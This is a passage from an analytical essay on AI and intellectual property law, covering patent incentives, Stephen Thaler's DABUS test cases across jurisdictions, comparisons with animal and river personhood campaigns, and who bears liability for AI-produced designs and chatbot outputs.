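Even if machines do invent alone, their inventions may not need patents. Abbott says patents would encourage the people who build and run the machines. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation stage impact assessment on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2021) explains that a firm takes on a research project if it expects the profit to at least cover the cost. A patent raises the profit by keeping copiers away, and a longer patent raises it further, so more projects go ahead. But customers pay higher prices while a patent lasts, which is why patents expire.

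In a hypothetical case, a patent on a drone bracket earns its owner an extra £1 million a year, and the bracket cost £5 million to design. Ignoring interest and the risk of failure, the firm needs five years of protection to recover the design cost. If an AI system cuts that cost to £500,000, six months is enough, and customers who pay the higher price for the rest of a 20-year patent get nothing for the extra money.

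The case for patents is stronger for medicines, the Artificial Inventor Project's most persuasive example, because finding a molecule faster doesn't make its clinical trials any cheaper. But this is an argument for rewarding the testing, and a right tied to the trials would do that more directly than a patent, whoever or whatever found the molecule. Until legislatures create such a right and make it last long enough, a company deciding whether to pay for trials has good reason to care about the patent.

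The impact assessment also warns against giving AI inventions a shorter term of protection. Firms have to train staff and rebuild their systems before they can use AI, so some might keep their older methods if AI inventions received less protection than human ones.

Without patents, firms may turn to secrecy. That works for a factory process but not for a bracket, which a competitor can buy and measure. If patents were refused, firms would therefore lose most on products that are easy to copy, while the public would lose most on processes that firms kept secret.

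### Too many patents, and what counts as obvious

Patents also burden other inventors. If AI makes inventing fast and cheap, the companies that adopt it first could patent a wide range of designs and make newcomers pay for licences or work around the patents. Economists call a dense overlap of patent rights a patent thicket. In a 2013 study for the British office, Hall, Helmers and colleagues measured thickets by counting groups of three firms in which each held earlier patents that limited the claims of the other two. They found thickets mainly in telecoms, computing and audio-visual technology. Their data ran from 1981 to 2009, so the study can't show whether AI makes thickets worse. According to the impact assessment, filing and renewal fees put some limit on the number of patents.

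Patent offices could also use the existing test of obviousness to refuse patents on inventions that have become easy to make. If engineers routinely put their problems to an AI system, a bracket that any current system would produce at the first request starts to look obvious. The standard would rise without changing the statute, and it would apply to everyone, including people who hide the AI's role.

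This test would be awkward to apply because an examiner would have to work out what a typical system would have answered on the filing date, even though the same request can produce different answers. A deeper problem is that the test measures how hard an invention was to find, not what it costs to bring to market. A molecule that every laboratory's AI would suggest might fail the test, even though nobody will pay for the trials without protection. A stricter standard would remove many pointless patents, but also some of those that the incentive argument supports best.

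### The British consultation

The British government asked for views on these questions between 29 October 2021 and 7 January 2022. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* set out four options for inventions devised by AI.

| Option | Named as inventor | First owner | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A human who devised the invention; otherwise no patent | The inventor, or whoever takes the right from the inventor | 20 years |
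| Wider definition of "inventor" | The person who made the necessary arrangements | That person | 20 years |
| AI accepted as inventor | The AI system, or nobody | The person who made the necessary arrangements | 20 years |
| A separate, weaker right | Left open | Left open | Under 20 years |

The wider definition resembles the German approach. Accepting AI as the inventor would give Thaler much of what he wants, but the right would go to the person who made the arrangements, who may not own the machine.

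For the separate right, the government suggested either a stricter test of obviousness or no such test, with automatic protection for anything new. It saw that either option could lead applicants to misstate the AI's role. They would hide it if the new right were weaker than a patent, and might claim an AI had done people's work if the right were quicker or easier to get.

In June 2022 the government decided to change nothing. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, most respondents felt that AI was not yet advanced enough to invent without human intervention. The office received 88 written submissions. More than 60 people also took part in roundtable discussions, according to *Patents and AI* by Potter Clarkson, a firm that later represented Thaler in the High Court. Those numbers cover copyright and data mining as well as patents, and respondents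 chose whether to take part, so the result shows what interested parties thought, not what AI could do.

The respondents were also judging the AI systems of 2021 and early 2022, so their answer is a poor guide to later systems. Another of their concerns doesn't depend on what AI can do. Boult Wade Tennant reports that some feared a change in Britain alone would hurt applicants abroad, since a company that named an AI on its British patent might then be refused a patent in the United States or at the European Patent Office.

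### How little the economic evidence shows

The UK Intellectual Property Office said in its impact assessment that it could not quantify the likely effect of any option. The available figures on firms' use of AI didn't separate inventing from other uses such as marketing. The office had a survey of innovative firms for 2016 to 2018, in which 0.8 per cent rated patents as highly important for protecting their innovations and 2.6 per cent gave secrecy the same rating. Those figures include many firms that never make anything patentable. Larger firms valued patents more, and the office expected drug, electronics and transport manufacturers to gain most from a change.

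The UK Intellectual Property Office also commissioned a study of why people invest in AI. Researchers approached 96 people from companies, universities, investors and other organisations, and interviewed 21 of them between November 2021 and January 2022. The interviewees cared most about finding skilled staff. They regarded Britain's intellectual property rules as a "background hygiene factor", meaning something they expected to work and otherwise didn't think about. But the report also found that investors typically want to see patents, partly because they can sell them if the company fails.

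Neither finding settles much. Only 13 per cent of the interviewees were investors, which is about three people. The questions also covered investing in AI businesses, whose patents usually protect the AI itself, and not whether a drug company would pay for trials of a molecule that an AI had found.

Kretschmer, Meletti and Porangaba (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, told the consultation that there was "no compelling economic evidence" for recognising AI as an inventor. They argued that anyone who wants a new intellectual property right should have to show what it would cost, who would pay, and why the benefits justify it, because such rights are almost impossible to remove. Thaler has not met that burden. His policy argument failed in an American district court for lack of evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Court of Appeal decides on whether DABUS is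 a patent inventor*.

It is fair to put the burden of proof on those who want the right, since a patent restricts everyone else. But in 2022 the evidence would have been hard to find even if they were correct. Boult Wade Tennant notes that missed opportunities are difficult to identify, because a project that nobody started leaves no record.

Drug companies may have better records, because they often drop molecules they have already found. A researcher could compare molecules first proposed by AI with molecules first proposed by chemists, matched by disease and expected cost of trials. If companies abandoned the AI's molecules more often and recorded doubts about the patent as the reason, that would be strong evidence for some form of protection. If they took both kinds into trials at the same rate, advocates of such protection would lose their best example. The comparison would have to include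 molecules for which the company admitted internally that no chemist had contributed much, since a company that can name a chemist as the inventor has little reason to drop a molecule over doubts about the patent.

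## Whether test cases have moved the law

Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be an Inventor* describes Stephen Thaler's patent filings as a way to test the law and start a debate. A campaign can do both without winning a patent, so the fact that Thaler has lost most of his cases doesn't by itself show that bringing them was a mistake.

The test cases could succeed in four ways: Thaler could get a patent or a copyright, a court could change the rule on who counts as an inventor or author, a legislature or patent office could change that rule, or the cases could draw public attention to a question most people had ignored. Attention is the easiest of these to get, but its effect on later events is the hardest to trace. The campaign deserves credit for a change in the law only if the change wouldn't have happened anyway.

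### The results so far

The Artificial Inventor Project filed its patent application in 18 jurisdictions, and Thaler also sought copyright in the United States and India. The table draws mainly on WIPO's August 2026 survey and the project's own list, last updated on 6 March 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main decision | Result for Thaler | Ground | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | July 2021, patent office | Won, with DABUS as inventor | The form was in order | Patent granted |
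| Germany | June 2024, Federal Court of Justice | Won on his last request, naming himself | A human with enough influence on the result can be the inventor | Back at the patent office; lesser right granted in 2022 |
| Switzerland | June 2025, Federal Administrative Court | Won on his third choice, naming himself | He trained the system and recognised the result | Back at the patent office |
| Britain | December 2023, Supreme Court | Lost | An inventor must be human | Closed, after a second defeat in 2025 |
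| European Patent Office | December 2021 and February 2026, boards of appeal | Lost twice | An inventor needs legal capacity; later forms were unclear | Another divisional application filed |
| United States | August 2022, Federal Circuit | Lost | "Individual" means a human | Closed in April 2023 |
| Australia | April 2022, Full Court | Lost, after an earlier win | The right must start with a human inventor | Closed in November 2022 |
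| Japan | March 2026, Supreme Court | Lost | Only a human's invention gives a right to a patent | Closed |
| Israel | December 2025, Tel Aviv-Jaffa District Court | Lost | The ordinary meaning of "inventor" | Closed |
| Saudi Arabia | January 2024, patent office | Lost, after initial acceptance | An inventor must be a natural person | Closed |
| Taiwan | Final refusal before March 2026 | Lost | An AI cannot be an inventor | Closed |
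| Singapore | None | No ruling | None | Abandoned in September 2023 |
| India | April 2026, patent office | Lost | An inventor must be able to hold rights; the container was obvious | Refused |
| Canada | June 2025, Commissioner of Patents | Lost | An inventor must be a natural person | Appeal pending |
| New Zealand | March 2023, High Court | Lost | The history of the statute | Before the Court of Appeal |
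| South Korea | May 2024, Seoul High Court | Lost | An inventor must be a natural person | Appeal pending |
| China | January 2024, patent office | Lost | An inventor must be able to have civil rights | Court challenge pending |
| Brazil | Patent office, after a 2022 legal opinion | Lost | An inventor must be a natural person | Unclear |
| United States (copyright) | March 2025, D.C. Circuit | Lost | An author must be human | Closed in March 2026 |
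| India (copyright) | August 2026, Copyright Office | Lost | Thaler could be the author but refused | Appeal pending |

Only the South African patent names DABUS as the inventor. In Germany and Switzerland, Thaler can continue his applications with himself named as the inventor, but the patent offices still have to examine them. The other 15 patent applications have failed so far.

The project's list is out of date in places. It shows the Indian application as awaiting initial examination, but India's patent office had issued an examination report in October 2021, and it refused the application about six weeks after the list's last update. The list also shows the Singapore application as pending, but WIPO records that it passed the formalities check in October 2022 and was abandoned eleven months later, so nobody there ruled on whether a machine can be an inventor.

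The project lists an appeal in Brazil as pending. But the Brazilian patent office's *Artificial Intelligence and Inventorship in Brazilian Legislation* (INPI, 2025) says the office had received no notice of a court challenge. Thaler may have gone to court since then.

The pending appeals could still improve Thaler's record. In *Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI*, Bennett Jones expected a single Canadian judge to hear his case in the second half of 2026, and there is no sign of a ruling yet.

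### What the campaign's choices gained and cost

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter, distinguishes people who go to court once and need to win from "repeat players" such as insurers, who can give up a single case for the sake of a better rule and who settle cases that look likely to set a bad precedent. Thaler shares the repeat player's aim, since he has passed up patents to get rulings. But he has only one set of facts, so when judges found a weakness in them, his lawyers had no other claimant to put before the next court.

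The most important choice in Thaler's project was to say that no human had invented anything, which made it hard for officials to avoid the question of whether an AI can be an inventor. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, a 2026 paper on how patent, copyright and liability law should treat people and AI systems that create things together, describes the questions in his cases as clear-cut only because no human took part.

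The rulings help few other people. Most people who invent with AI contribute to the invention themselves, and the Federal Circuit said it was not ruling on their inventions. Australia's High Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal partly because nobody had argued over whether he was the inventor. His statements that the AI was the inventor also stayed on file, and his later attempts to name himself failed in Britain and at the European Patent Office because he kept repeating them.

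Some researchers want test cases with different facts. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) discusses how to design an experiment to shape case law on inventions that people make with AI's help. Such a case would be more complicated because a court would have to work out who did what, but the ruling would matter to many more applicants.

The worldwide campaign also depended on unpaid lawyers, because a patent on a food container could hardly have earned enough to fund litigation on this scale. The firms did get some publicity from IP Stars, a directory of intellectual property lawyers, which named them in a summary of the decisions.

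Free lawyers also took away the usual reason to stop. A client paying by the hour would probably have named a person years ago and taken whatever patent was on offer. (Thaler still had to pay some costs himself when he lost, as in Switzerland.)

Filing in many countries gave the project more chances to find a sympathetic court. If Thaler had filed only in Britain and the United States, he would have won nothing. Filing more widely got him the South African patent and Justice Beach's ruling in the same week of 2021, and later the decisions in Germany and Switzerland.

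The losses also added up. When Canada refused the application, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) listed the earlier defeats in the United States, Britain and Australia and at the European Patent Office, and called the Canadian conclusions "unsurprising". Foreign rulings don't bind a Canadian judge, but a judge Thaler asks to be the first to accept a machine inventor will want to know why so many others declined.

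Appealing to the highest courts was the riskiest choice, because a supreme court's reading of a statute binds every lower court until the legislature changes the law. After the British Court of Appeal split in 2021, Thaler could still cite Lord Justice Birss's dissent on what an applicant has to put on the form. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view too in 2023. Managing IP's *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules* called the ruling a "final defeat" for his legal team.

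The US Supreme Court declined to hear Stephen Thaler's two cases, so it ruled on neither. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that his copyright defeat closely matches his earlier patent defeat. The patent defeat was more damaging because only one appeals court hears patent appeals, so no other appeals court could disagree with it.

Thaler's refusals to name a human inventor make sense for a test case, because naming one would have ended the dispute without a ruling on whether the machine could be an inventor. In India, his refusal in June 2026 at least led to a reasoned decision that he can appeal. It is harder to see what he gained by refusing at the European Patent Office in 2024, when he risked the patent over a question he had already lost there.

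Thaler's lasting gains have come mostly from fallback arguments, as in Germany and Switzerland. Even some of the decisions against him help people who use AI. The European board that rejected DABUS as an inventor in 2021 agreed, according to WIPO, that patentable inventions aren't limited to those conceived by humans and that it doesn't matter how somebody made an invention.

The German ruling is the best example of a change that might not have come without Thaler, or at least not for a long time. He named a machine on the application form, which gave the court a reason to decide how much a person must contribute to count as the inventor. A company that used AI and named an engineer would never have raised that question.

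### How offices and legislatures responded

WIPO's patent committee decided in 2022 to compile information on how countries deal with AI inventors, and it has since asked governments for information three times. The compilation has a section on DABUS, the only section that the 2026 revision set out to update. It probably wouldn't exist in this form without Thaler's cases, though WIPO was already holding wider discussions about AI by 2020. The compilation describes fully autonomous AI inventors as "still inconceivable" and therefore of only theoretical interest for now. It also concentrates on existing law rather than on what the law should be.

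Britain and South Korea both asked the public about AI inventors. The British consultation of 2021 and 2022 also covered copyright and data mining, so the government would probably have held one without the test cases, but it might not have asked about machine inventors so early. The consultation did not change the law. Managing IP reports that South Korea's patent office published the results of a survey on AI inventors after winning in court in 2023. Korean law still requires an inventor to be human.

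Several patent offices now state in their instructions that an inventor must be human. Australia's manual for examiners discusses the DABUS ruling and summarises how to identify a human inventor. According to Brooks Kushman (2026), the US patent office's November 2025 guidance applies the Federal Circuit's ruling to ordinary research with AI.

Thaler can't take much credit for the American guidance. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the patent office to write the first version, and the office would have had to address inventorship anyway. Applicants can often keep the date of an earlier foreign application, but Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* notes that the American office won't accept such a claim if the foreign application names an AI as the only inventor. That rule does look like a response to Thaler, since hardly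 anyone else files such applications.

China's examination guidelines barred applicants from listing an AI as an inventor even before the latest amendment, as shown in the two versions quoted by the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner. The amended version also requires true identity details for every inventor. Because the guidelines forbid false inventors in general, the patent office may have been more worried about made-up people than about AI.

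In Brazil, the cases did reach the legislature, where congressman Júnior Mano introduced Bill 303/2024 in February 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *Brazilian Congressman introduces bill to allow AI as inventor* reports that he cited DABUS in the bill's justification. The bill would have made an AI system both the inventor and the owner of the patent, which was more than Thaler had ever asked for. INPI objected that the bill would create a right with no basis in Brazil's constitution.

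In October 2024 Leonardo Gadelha, the congressman reviewing the bill, proposed a replacement that gave ownership to a human, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Brazil* and INPI. Applicants would have had to say whether AI did none, some, most or all of the work, and the patent's length would have depended on the answer. INPI supported only the human ownership rule. It thought the rest would break Brazil's commitments under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing.

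INPI's lawyers had earlier concluded that accepting an AI as an inventor would require specific legislation, possibly after international treaties to make countries' rules uniform. INPI's *Parecer CGPI 27 2024* (2024) repeats that opinion.

A second Brazilian bill, *PL 3936 2024* (2024), also discussed DABUS. In May 2026 a congressional committee replaced its text with one that allows only humans to be inventors and treats AI as a tool, according to Chambers' *AI-Assisted Inventions in Brazil*. INPI's draft guidelines similarly rule out patents for anything an AI invents without human intervention. Thaler's cases may have led Brazilian politicians to take up the subject sooner, but so far the politicians have moved away from his position that an AI can be an inventor.

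### Whether the campaign failed

Before 2018, few courts had considered whether a machine could be an inventor. A drug company with a valuable molecule and good records of how its AI had found it could have argued the question with little precedent against it. In Britain, Australia, Japan and the United States, the company would now have to overcome the rulings against Thaler. Better evidence about the machine wouldn't help much, because the judges mostly assumed that DABUS had done what Thaler said and ruled against him on the statutes. No legislature has adopted the rule the project proposed, either.

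Defenders of the campaign can reply that clear rules are useful even to people who dislike them. A company now knows that it must name a human inventor, and it can plan its research and keep its records accordingly. The benefit is real but modest, because most patent lawyers would have given the same advice in 2018.

The legal scholar Douglas NeJaime argued in *Winning Through Losing* (2011) that skilled advocates can also use a court defeat to rally supporters and take their case to other institutions, including legislatures. This is difficult for Thaler's side because his defeats harm few people. A company that invents with AI can usually name an employee as the inventor, so it has little reason to lobby for a right to name the machine. Applicants who sincerely believe that no human was the inventor, and won't sign a form naming one, have the most reason to complain, but hardly any besides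 Thaler have come forward.

Even a win might have changed less than the project's members hoped. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts seldom bring about major social change unless other branches of government support them. His best-known example is school segregation, which the US Supreme Court ruled against in 1954. Nearly ten years later, only about one in a hundred Black children in the South attended school with white children, and the figure rose quickly only after Congress and federal officials acted. A patent ruling is easier to put into effect, because the patent office just has to follow it, but a legislature that disliked a ruling in Thaler's favour could have reversed it with a one-sentence amendment.

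The campaign was most successful at getting attention. According to IP Stars, Thaler appeared on Managing IP's list of the 50 most influential people in intellectual property in 2020, before any court had ruled in his favour. National news organisations also followed the cases, including New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, in *Judge terminates programmer's bid to have AI credited as an inventor*. Much of the attention to the patent cases came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when few people outside the field were thinking about what AI might invent.

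Thaler had less influence on copyright. The US Copyright Office had required a human author since at least 1973, and its later decisions about prompts came from claims by Kris Kashtanova and Jason Allen. The spread of commercial image generators would have forced the Office to take a position even if Thaler had never sued.

### Monkeys, elephants and rivers

Animal rights campaigners have also gone to court to win legal status for nonhumans. In 2015 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued the photographer David Slater on behalf of Naruto, a macaque that it said had photographed itself with Slater's camera in Indonesia. Unlike Thaler, PETA wanted the nonhuman creator to own the copyright.

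PETA was also more willing to compromise. In 2017 the two sides settled, and Slater agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities that protect macaques. But the appeals court refused to drop the case, and in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) it held that the Copyright Act doesn't allow animals to sue. Judge Howell later cited this precedent in her ruling against Thaler.

The campaign by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, resembles Thaler's more closely. Since 2013 the group has asked courts in several states to free chimpanzees and elephants through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. New York's highest court ruled 5 to 2 in 2022 that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, could not use it. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled the same way on five other elephants in January 2025. As with DABUS, the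 campaigners took much the same argument from court to court and lost in the highest courts.

The animal cases have still won more sympathy than Thaler's. Two New York judges wrote long dissents in favour of Happy, an elephant, and in 2023 the city of Ojai in California passed an ordinance recognising elephants' right to liberty. One reason may be that Happy could have moved to a sanctuary after a win. DABUS would gain nothing from a ruling for Thaler, so concern for the machine's interests would give a judge no extra reason to rule for him.

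Efforts to win legal recognition for rivers have been more successful, at least where a legislature acted. In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. Māori tribes had pressed claims to the river since the nineteenth century, including in a court case that began in 1938 and ended in defeat in 1962. The 2017 Act settled their claims against the government. It created an office to act for the river, held jointly by one person nominated by the tribes and one by the government, and set up a fund for the river's health.

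In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand, acting alone, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons. The state government complained that its new duties were unclear and that the rivers also flow through other states. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

Parliament acted 55 years after the Whanganui tribes lost in court, which is encouraging for other losing litigants. But the tribes were people with an old grievance that the government had its own reasons to settle, and nobody has a comparable claim on behalf of DABUS. The river's supporters also wanted legal personality itself, so that someone could speak for the river, whereas Thaler only wants an office to record DABUS as the inventor and let him own the invention.

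### State laws that deny AI legal personality

Some American states have legislated against all of these claims at once. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. In 2023 North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of a person. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals and the weather.

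Those lists suggest that the legislators were thinking mainly about nature and animals. In Utah, campaigners had called for legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. None of the three laws mentions Thaler, DABUS or inventors. Their wording doesn't show whether a sponsor brought up Thaler's cases in debate, but the campaigns for rivers and animals are enough to explain the laws.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett in 2025, deals only with AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage and owning property, including intellectual property. The intellectual property ban comes closest to the subject of Thaler's cases, but he has always said he doesn't want AI to own intellectual property.

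These state laws don't affect Thaler's own claims, because federal law governs patents and copyright in the United States. They would matter more to a future campaign to have an AI system recognized as a legal person. In Idaho, North Dakota or Utah, its lawyers couldn't argue, as Thaler did about inventors, that the legislature had never considered machines.

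## Who answers for what an AI system creates

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have ruled out legal personality for AI, but someone still has to pay when a design produced by an AI system injures a customer. The rulings on AI inventors determine only whom an applicant can truthfully name as the inventor, and who can then license or sell the patent. Other rules cover infringing someone else's rights and injuring people, and they mostly apply in the same way regardless of who the inventor was.

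### One container and four responsibilities

Suppose a kitchenware company runs its own AI system and asks it for a soup container that stacks without slipping. The system returns a finished design, with ridges that lock each container to the next and a new kind of steam vent in the lid. The company makes and sells the container, but a rival already holds a patent on any food container with locking ridges. The ridges also leave the wall too thin in one place, and a container splits and scalds a customer.

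If the company wants a patent on the vent, it has to tell the patent office who the inventor was, and it is responsible for the accuracy of that statement however the courts rule on AI inventors. In Abbott and Thaler's view, it should name the AI system. If only a human can be an inventor and nobody on the staff contributed to the vent, the company cannot truthfully name anyone. Under the German approach, it can name the employee who set the system to work, and that employee may later have to explain what he or she did.

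The rulings matter most when somebody wants to use the design. A school meals supplier that wanted to make the vented lid would need a licence from the company if the company owned the patent, either as the machine's owner or as the employer of the person it had named as inventor. If no human invented the vent, there is no patent on it and the supplier can copy it for free. India's Copyright Office had this kind of transaction in mind when it insisted that the register name someone who could grant a licence.

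The rival's claim doesn't depend on any of this. Under Britain's Patents Act, a company infringes a patent if it makes or sells the patented product without the owner's consent, even if it designed the product independently or had a machine design it. Patenting the vent wouldn't help either, because a patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention but doesn't permit the owner to use what others have already patented. A company can avoid paying damages in Britain if it didn't know about the rival's patent and had no reason to, though using an AI system seems a poor excuse for not searching the patent register. A court can still order a company that avoids damages to stop infringing.

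The customer scalded by the container doesn't need to know who invented it either. In most countries, the company is the natural one to sue because it made and sold the container.

| | The AI system is the inventor and its owner gets the patent | Only a human can be the inventor | The person who caused the invention is the inventor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the patent application | The company, which names the AI system | The company, which has nobody to name | The company, which names an employee |
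| Who can license the vent | The company, as the machine's owner | Nobody, and anyone may copy it | The company, as the employer |
| Who answers to the rival | The company | The company | The company |
| Who answers to the customer | The company | The company | The company |

If the kitchenware company only rents the AI system, Thaler's accession theory would by default give the patent to the system's owner. But the kitchenware company would still make and sell the containers, so it could owe money to the rival and the customer without owning any part of the design.

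### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for what their AI systems produce. Air Canada did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case about a refund before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to another page of the website that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied in time but got no refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

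Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He said customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

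The Air Canada chatbot case is often cited but is a weak precedent. Air Canada never explained its argument and didn't file the contract terms it relied on, so nobody really defended the idea that a chatbot is responsible for what it says. The idea wouldn't have helped the airline much, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their employees carelessly tell customers, even though each employee is a separate legal person.

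### Song lyrics and false statements in Germany

The Munich court LG München I considered a better-argued version of the same defence in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), usually known as *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine songs that OpenAI had used to train its models. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics, at least in part, without searching the web when GEMA's lawyers asked it questions as simple as "What are the words of this song?"

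OpenAI argued that the user who typed the question was responsible for the answer. The judges disagreed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and trained them until they retained the lyrics, while a user who typed a simple question had only set off the copying. German law can treat the customer of an online radio-recording service as the one making the copy, but the court found that OpenAI controlled far more of the content than such a service does. It left open the possibility that a user who provokes an infringing answer might be responsible instead.

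The judges also considered two copyright exceptions, for quotation and for pastiche. They held that a model can't quote, because quoting means engaging with somebody's work for a purpose, and that it can't produce a pastiche, because it has no personality to express. The machine's lack of personality, which counted against giving it rights in Thaler's cases, deprived the company of a defence in Munich. The ruling seems right for the plain questions GEMA's lawyers asked, but a court would have to consider the purpose of a user who asks for a parody.

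Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the case is now before Munich's higher regional court. The lower court that decided it also ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American music generator, on 31 July 2026, though that judgment isn't final either. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the court again held the provider liable instead of the user, and rejected compliance with the EU's AI Act as a defence.

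Munich judges have ruled similarly on false statements. On 28 May 2026 they ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from repeating false claims about a publishing house. Vetrugno (2026) recounts in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a summary had wrongly described the publisher as running subscription scams. Google said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports that the judges rejected this because the summary was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

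The EU's highest court hasn't yet decided who answers for a chatbot's output. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court on its first generative AI case. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, he suggested that Google could be liable if answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe a publisher's rights. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) also warned that intellectual property law can deal with only "a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

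The courts in the song, search and airline cases could decide who was liable without deciding whether the machine was an author. They looked at who had built the system, run it or made it available to the public. Most of these rulings could still change on appeal, but a different result would probably make the user responsible or leave the victim without a claim. The companies made no argument that would have allowed a court to make the machine itself pay.

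### Injuries and the EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules already made the manufacturer of a faulty container liable without proof of carelessness, so the scalded customer could have sued the kitchenware company under them too. The main change is that software now counts as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that, according to the Directive's introduction, states should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

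The Directive defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person who makes a product, has somebody else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. An AI system is neither kind of person, so it can't be the manufacturer. A company that uses an AI system to design its containers and then makes them is clearly a manufacturer. The customer has to prove that the container was defective and caused the injury. However, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

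If the kitchenware company had rented the AI system, the customer might also be able to sue its developer, depending on what the system supplied. The Directive treats a digital file that directly controls a 3D printer or other machine tool as a product, so a developer that sold a faulty printing file could be liable for the split wall. A written description of the same container looks more like information, which isn't a product under the Directive. The customer could still claim that the AI software itself was defective, but would have to connect that defect to the thin wall. Most customers would sue the company whose name was on the container and leave that company to recover the money from the developer.

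The EU's new liability rules are meant to ensure that there is always "a business within the EU that can be held liable", one lawyer told Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024). The rules cover only certain kinds of harm. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money they lose. Moffatt lost only money, so a European passenger in the same position would still need a contract or negligence claim.

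National legislatures also have to put the Directive into their own law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's government had not introduced a bill five days before the deadline. An individual generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until the state has implemented it, so an Austrian customer may have to use the old rules for a while. The delay makes little difference for a soup container, but it matters more to somebody injured by software alone.

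The European Commission had also proposed separate rules to help people sue when AI causes harm through someone's fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back. They disagree about what victims must prove and against which business, a dispute that would not change even if every patent office accepted DABUS as an inventor.

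### Liability for something nobody owns

A company can therefore be liable for an AI system's output even though nobody has any rights in it. In one example from the GEMA case, lawyers asked ChatGPT for the chorus and first verse of the German pop song "36 Grad". It reproduced the chorus word for word but made up the verse. The court held OpenAI liable for the chorus. The made-up verse probably belongs to nobody, because German copyright protects only human creations and the lawyers had contributed nothing but a question.

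The kitchenware company would be in a similar position in a country that accepts only human inventors. It would have to compensate the rival and the customer, but couldn't stop anyone from copying the vent. This can look unfair because the staff would have done too little to earn a patent but enough to owe damages.

The company owes damages because it sold the container, and it would owe the same if it had copied the design from a hundred-year-old catalogue. A café is liable for spoiled soup even though it has no patent on soup, and somebody who photocopies a novel infringes copyright without becoming an author. The company has the money from selling containers to set against its risks. A patent would also let it stop competitors, but patent law grants that power in exchange for a new invention, not for taking on liability.

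Limiting liability to inventors and authors would also have bad results. A company could avoid claims by leaving more of the work to its machines and keeping its staff away from the design, so the companies that checked their products least would have the best defence.

The asymmetry is mostly sensible, but it leaves two difficulties, one of which concerns users. A shop owner who asks for a logo and prints the result on bags may be copying a protected drawing from the training data. The Munich court held the company that ran the system responsible for the first copy, but printing the bags is the shop owner's own act, and the owner has no way to inspect the training data. Some AI companies promise to cover such claims for business customers. That seems fairer than leaving the loss with the shop, and it could be a legal duty instead of a term in some contracts.

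The other difficulty is the cost of making products safe. After the accident, the kitchenware company might spend months testing thicker walls. Competitors could then copy the corrected container without paying for the tests, though they would be liable for injuries from their own copies. This is a reason to reward the testing, as with drug trials.

### Whether an AI person would protect its makers

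Machines could themselves become liable if legislatures gave them legal personality. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. That year, in *Of, for, and by the People*, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant criticised legal personality for machines, warning that people could use such a machine to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct.

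In the container case, the kitchenware company might register its AI system as a legal person and put the design business in the system's name, while keeping the profits. The customer would then have to sue a program that owned nothing unless somebody had given it money. A judgment would not compensate the customer, and it would not make the next container safer because losing would not deter the program.

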